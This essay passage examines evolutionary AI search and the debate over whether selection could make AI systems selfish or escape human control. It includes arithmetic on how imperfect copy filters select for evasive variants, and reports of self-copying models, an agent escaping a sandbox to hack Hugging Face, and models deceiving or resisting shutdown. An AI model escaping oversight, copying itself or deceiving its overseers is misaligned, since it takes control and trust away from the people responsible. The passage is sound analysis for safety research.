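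The failure of the version without an archive shows that a small amount of information can still matter a great deal. Novikov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AlphaEvolve. When they gave the model the original program every time, instead of programs from the archive, results were much worse on both problems they tried. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model, so AlphaEvolve needed both selection and a good proposer to get its best results.

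These experiments are strong evidence that evolution is a useful way to get more out of a trained model. Like the fine-tuning experiments, they are weak evidence for the sufficiency claim, because the search starts with a trained model. None of them even changed the model's weights. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved better tools and workflows around a fixed model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's capabilities limit the system.

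How much such tools add also depends on how well the model performs without them. On DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues compared their evolved agent with GPT-6 Astra in a simple standard agent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 82.1% | 13.3 points |
| Medium | 76.8% | 85.7% | 8.9 points |
| High | 83.0% | 85.7% | 2.7 points |

Letting the model reason for longer achieved most of the improvement that evolution added at low effort. Evolution might have added more at high effort if the agent had evolved at that setting, and scores near the top of a test leave less room for improvement. But the pattern suggests that some evolved tools compensate for weaknesses that a better model would not have.

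Evolution could have a larger role if it improved the models themselves. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, has done this in a small way by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. Zhang and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite the programs that train their models, but they didn't try this because of the computation involved. Doing so would bring the method closer to Clune's AI-generating algorithms. (Clune is an author of both *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents*.) If each candidate required a new large model, evaluation would take months, making this kind of evolution even slower. A search on small models would be much faster, but its discoveries might not carry over to large ones.

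If AGI came about this way, evolution would have been one tool in a project based on gradient descent and human knowledge. This route is plausible, but it differs from the original proposal, in which selection would produce a general mind without starting from one. It would still need an evaluator for general intelligence, which nobody has.

### Readable code from an opaque author

The code these searches produce is much easier for people to understand than Thompson's circuits. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over one produced by deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to the design of a Google chip, in the language that hardware engineers use, and the chip's designers checked that it was correct. Nobody needed to understand the model that had written the code in either case,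 because a reviewer can check a short program without knowing how its author thinks.

This works less well for agents, because an agent's code calls a language model every time it runs. In the paper-reviewing experiments, for example, the evolved agents contained checklists and decision rules that anyone can read. But the model still determined whether a paper met each criterion, and reading the code doesn't show how.

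These systems also write down reasons for their changes. One hyperagent noted that an earlier version had judged papers too harshly, that a correction had made it too lenient, and what the next version should try. No earlier kind of artificial evolution produced such a record. The record helps people audit the search, but a model's stated reason for an edit may not be what produced it, so an auditor still has to test the edit.

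It also matters when people check the code. AlphaEvolve's users can wait for the search to finish and check only the winning program, but an agent that edits its own successors has to run before anyone has reviewed it, unless a person approves every step. Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents therefore ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated environments with limits on time and access) and kept a full record of every change. At about one new agent every four hours, a person could keep up with the reviews, but Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may come to evolve much faster than people can audit them.

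People still steer all of these searches, but successive systems have put more within evolution's reach:

| System | What evolution can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of a program, and some of the prompt | the evaluator and the models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own code | the procedure for proposing improvements, the choice of parents, the tests and the models |
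| Hyperagents | the agent's code and its procedure for proposing improvements | the choice of parents, the tests and the models |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the agents, their improver and their evaluators | the examples that evaluators must judge correctly, the rules of the search and the models |

Zhang and colleagues kept the choice of parents and the tests fixed in their main experiments with hyperagents, partly for safety, though they report early results from letting the choice of parents evolve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine shows that people can give up direct control of the evaluator and still constrain it with labelled examples. These examples protect only against the faults they reveal. The biased reviewer did well on its labelled papers, and the researchers found its leniency towards AI writing only because they looked for it.

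Steering the search also takes a lot of work, even when people fully control the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Often they could not state what they wanted until they saw what the search did with an earlier attempt. De Garis's engineers faced a similar burden. Language models have made the programs much easier to produce and read, but someone still has to work out what the score should reward.

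## Arguments from breeding and natural selection about control

People still steer the evolutionary searches that use language models, but they can stop and inspect the systems those searches run on. Nobody has tested whether people could keep control of evolving systems as capable as themselves, so the debate relies on precedents from biology. Optimists cite the dogs and crops that people have bred for thousands of years, while pessimists cite bacteria, which keep evolving resistance to antibiotics.

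### Selection without a breeder

The current debate grew out of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He illustrates this with an imagined market. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it tends to win business, and other companies copy it or fall behind. People check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. Lawbreaking agents become more common even though nobody has decided that they should run the economy.

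*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI that helped researchers build more intelligent but less interpretable successors would count as selfish, even if it was only doing what they asked. *Instrumental succession* describes a similar loss of control, in which AI gradually takes over responsibility, without plotting to, while pursuing growth that people started.

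Hendrycks expects rapid change, because agents could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations might fit into a human lifetime. But evaluation limits the pace here too. If companies choose agents by quarterly profits, they select only four times a year, however quickly the agents rewrite themselves. Selection could be much faster among programs that spread by copying themselves.

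The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) replied in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the basic conditions of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people usually killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, which is reasonable for deciding whether evolution is happening but not for predicting what will evolve.

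Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. His *Darwinian spaces* place an evolving population along several dimensions, and AI development lies far from the typical biological case on most of those that matter here:

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | random mutation and recombination | mostly deliberate changes |
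| Size of changes | mostly small | sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | from one or two parents | from many systems, including competitors' |
| Who selects | nobody | developers, customers and regulators |

They consider the last row the most important, because a breeder who controls selection can shape a population even when its mutations are random. By the usual biological test, animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and go feral if they regain control of it. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems are fully domesticated by this test, because developers decide which models to build and release. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

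### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, brought the debate to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 with a warning titled *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their *breeder scenario*, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In their *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises in an open environment without human direction. The first corresponds to domestication and the second to going feral, so the two sides of the debate start from nearly the same distinction.

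Müller and colleagues doubt that human-level intelligence is the milestone to watch. The rabies virus is extremely simple, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, they also argue that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need to survive. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence might do serious harm if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

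Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring a major transition in evolution, a change in how living things store information and combine into larger units. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the researchers acknowledge that AI has not yet reached this point. AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and their developers' policies limit open-ended evolution.

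They expect AI evolution to be faster than biological evolution for reasons other than processor speed. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, borrow useful parts from one another as bacteria swap resistance genes, and use code written by humans instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry and Friederich think largely the same features make AI development less Darwinian. The two views are compatible, because directed changes speed up adaptation, while whoever controls selection determines what the systems adapt to.

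The two sides disagree about who controls selection now. Müller and colleagues see agents that rewrite their own code as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which of those agents reproduce. He is right about the published experiments, so they are poor evidence that the ecosystem scenario has begun.

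Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that selection on these models looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but platforms can later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and adversaries can select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that most domestication was similarly decentralised. Thousands of independent breeders shaped medieval crops and dogs, often without realising it, and their different preferences led in many directions rather than towards one selfish type. Boudry also argues that if somebody breeds an AI to attack others, the harm comes from that person's intentions rather than from blind evolution.

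This is a good answer to the claim that decentralisation amounts to blind selection, but it doesn't show that breeders get what they want. Darwin also described *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. AI users can select for flattery in the same way if they prefer answers that agree with them. Boudry himself lists sycophancy among the results of domestication, as a sign of how eager to please these systems are, but it is also an example of selection by people producing something that few of them intended.

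Market competition doesn't have to make this worse. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and accidents were expensive. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses, can fail in many more ways, and is less well understood. Airline passengers also have a direct interest in the safety of their own flight, whereas an AI system can serve its customer well and harm somebody else.

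### Control that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control copying will select most strongly for the ability to escape it. Bacteria and insects have evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides in this way.

Suppose a filter deletes 99% of the unauthorised copies of a program, but only half of the copies of a rare evasive variant. Each round multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 50. Even if the variant starts as one copy in a million, it makes up most of the population after four rounds. A weaker filter, which deletes half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the evasive ones, selects much less strongly for evasion and would take 35 rounds to produce the same result.

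But filtering also leaves fewer copies in which evasion could arise. If each surviving copy is replaced in the next round by ten new ones, and the filter deletes 99% of those, the number of copies of the ordinary program falls tenfold per round.

| Copies when control begins | Further copies made before the program dies out | Expected evasive copies, at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.01 |
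| 1 million | 11 million | 11 |

If people catch an outbreak early, it will almost certainly die out before an evasive copy appears, but a large outbreak will almost certainly produce one that spreads. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early enough. Health workers eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. However, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an edited version of Boudry's essay, notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease anyone has eradicated.

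Selection also needs variation that the copies can inherit. Most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich note, so they don't evolve. An AI agent might be much more dangerous because it could study the filter and rewrite its own code to get past it. Evasive copies could then be far more common than one in a million, and even a small outbreak might be hard to stop.

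Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually appear through accident or malice. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Virus writers and security companies have competed for decades without either side winning permanently. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He expects domesticated AI systems to help people hunt down feral ones.

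An observation selection effect weakens the evidence from parasites. A parasite that kills off its only host disappears as well, so the parasites alive today are mostly those that didn't. Parasites also need their hosts, whereas a feral AI would need people only for as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. And some species have caused mass destruction. Photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. Boudry concedes that human hunters drove several large mammals to extinction, but he replies that those mammals were much less intelligent than people, while people would have domesticated AI on their side. Domesticated AI would help only if it stayed under control as it became more intelligent.

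### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think domestication offers false reassurance about control. Farmers selected cattle and crops mainly for traits such as yield, which don't affect people's ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which reduces the advantage in intelligence that has kept people in charge of animals. Breeders have never produced an animal more intelligent than themselves, so the history of domestication can't show whether they could control one.

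Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that "goal" can mean either an animal's lasting drives, which serve its survival in almost any situation, or an AI system's narrow targets, which depend on the context. A language model does nothing until someone gives it an input.

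The chess example is less reassuring than it seems, because a chess program has no information about its operators and no way to act on them. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems with *situational awareness*, because such systems will be more powerful. A system with situational awareness knows what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. The biological evidence supports Boudry's claim that blind selection can produce a drive for self-preservation, but not his claim that nothing else can.

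The main rival explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Boudry considers this weak and speculative, and *The Selfish Machine* leaves it aside. But if it is correct, an AI could resist control without any evolutionary history, so showing that AI is domesticated would not rule this out.

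The sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people, and in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they warn that this gives the systems leverage. Boudry thinks most apparent deception comes from imitating human writing, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's genes, but a language model in use gains nothing from it. When developers catch a model deceiving, they train its successors not to.

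It makes little difference to the person deceived whether the model benefits. Retraining also works only against deception that developers detect, so it could favour systems that hide it better. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is circular, because an AI would hide selfish intentions only if it already had them. But Ofria's digital organisms had no intentions to hide, yet they evolved to behave differently when tested. This is a precedent, although those programs already copied themselves.

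Müller and colleagues report that AI models have already copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this as something that could lead to the ecosystem scenario, not as a product of evolution. Training would give models the ability to escape, and blind selection would begin only afterwards, among the copies, which is the reverse of the order Boudry has in mind. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent did this without an evolved drive to survive or generations of blind selection.

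### Judging a system by its behaviour

Even in the breeder scenario, people may select systems by their behaviour alone, without understanding how they work. Müller and colleagues call this *phenotypic evaluation*. They think it will become inevitable as evolvable AI grows more complex, and that it will miss rare but catastrophic failures. Developers may also have to give up some control to get a more useful system, which makes the danger worse.

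Boudry accepts that people will probably have to evaluate AI this way, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they produced useful dogs without knowing anything about genes or embryos. Their methods sometimes failed. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

Breeding is a reassuring precedent for common faults, which breeders soon notice, but much less so for rare ones. If an AI system passes a million independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about three in a million. If it handles a billion similar requests a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if a failure means a wrong answer, but not if one failure could cause a catastrophe. Copies of a model also share its faults, so one unusual situation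 could make many of them fail at once, whereas a vicious dog can harm only the people near it.

Developers have tools that traditional breeders lacked. They can rerun a test exactly, and *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using evolution itself to generate varied test situations that might expose rare failures. They can also inspect a system's internal workings, though people have fully explained only very small evolved systems. These tools make phenotypic evaluation better informed than it was in dog breeding, but a search for rare failures can still miss some.

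### Precaution and thresholds

Both sides want to prevent self-copying agents from spreading without supervision, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. They disagree about how urgent the danger is and how much to sacrifice to avoid it. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

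Boudry replies that precaution can do harm by depriving people of a technology's benefits. In 2021, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks. Unlike planning for the worst outcome regardless of cost, the Rio wording partly meets his objection, because it covers only cost-effective measures.

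A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without permission would place little burden on most AI users. But Müller and colleagues also want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can copy. The filter calculation suggests that if evasive variants are rare, catching outbreaks early could achieve much of the benefit without perfect control.

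Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would assess five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other changes persist in later versions
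- whether it can generate variation, for example by rewriting or merging its parts
- whether rewards, market success or evasion of controls favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or other means of acting on the world

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry, much as pedigree breeders do. Their conditions for release would include a ban on systems acquiring cloud computing without supervision, the ability to revoke any variant, and shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations.

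The list identifies the right properties, but it still needs measurable thresholds. A sandboxed search that automatically creates, changes and selects coding agents has most of the five properties, though its operators can stop it at any time. Epidemiologists address a similar problem by estimating the average number of people each case infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of surviving copies each copy makes without human approval. If this number stays below one, the population dies out unless a more successful variant appears. If it rises above one, the population can grow, and if the copies also vary, regulators may have little time to act.

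### People do not maximise their offspring

Human evolution, by contrast, suggests that steering selection may not be enough to control what a system pursues. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, but people seldom try to have as many as possible. They use contraception, adopt children and spend years on mathematics. The clearest case is the *demographic transition*, in which countries became richer, more children survived, and birth rates then fell, although parents could afford to raise more children.

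Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this comparison to AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A process that selects for one result can produce a system that plans towards goals of its own, as long as those goals led to that result under the conditions of selection. This does not require a feral stage or a survival instinct. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people survive when it led them to ripe fruit, but now leads many to overeat. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might produce one that seeks approval, and nobody would notice the difference until it found a way to win approval without helping.

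Human abilities grew enormously within a short span of evolutionary time, and some people expect a similar jump during AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause specific to evolution. The animals of each generation collectively perform many billions of learning steps but lose what they learned when they die, and selection only slightly changes the traits they pass on. According to the summary in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope argues that culture let people preserve some of this learning, and that this gain fully explains the jump. Culture may not explain everything, since other animals also pass on information outside their genes, but AI training differs as Pope describes, because each step changes a network that then continues to learn.

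Natural selection could only change the frequency of genes that built brains, which then acquired goals partly through experience. It could not correct a person's goals during their life. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that encode whatever goals a network has. In a forum comment, Pope says that optimisers with access to a system's internals give better control than those without it, even if their users don't understand how the system works.

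The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about AI. He argues that the same standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. A commenter replies that two cases can look alike but have such different causes that one provides no information about the other. Both points are reasonable, so whether evolution is evidence about AI depends on whether the cause in question is present in both cases.

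The analogy between natural selection and gradient descent partly holds for goals. Natural selection cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same number of descendants, just as gradient descent cannot distinguish between two networks that give identical outputs throughout training, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Both processes can therefore leave a system with goals that nobody intended. The extent of the divergence doesn't carry over, because gradient descent gets much more information from each step and can correct a network far more precisely. Human evolution is also only one case, so it can't establish how often a process of this kind goes wrong.

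Pope's reassurance largely holds for evolution strategies, which approximate gradient descent, but it doesn't extend to all artificial evolution. If an outer loop evolves a genome and each candidate then learns in an inner loop, selection acts only on the results of a lifetime, after the candidate has acquired its goals. Natural selection shaped people this way, and several proposals for evolving a brain-like system involve the same process. An experimenter could still do things that natural selection couldn't, such as place copies of the same candidate in many different worlds, compare what they pursue, and change the fitness function before the next generation.
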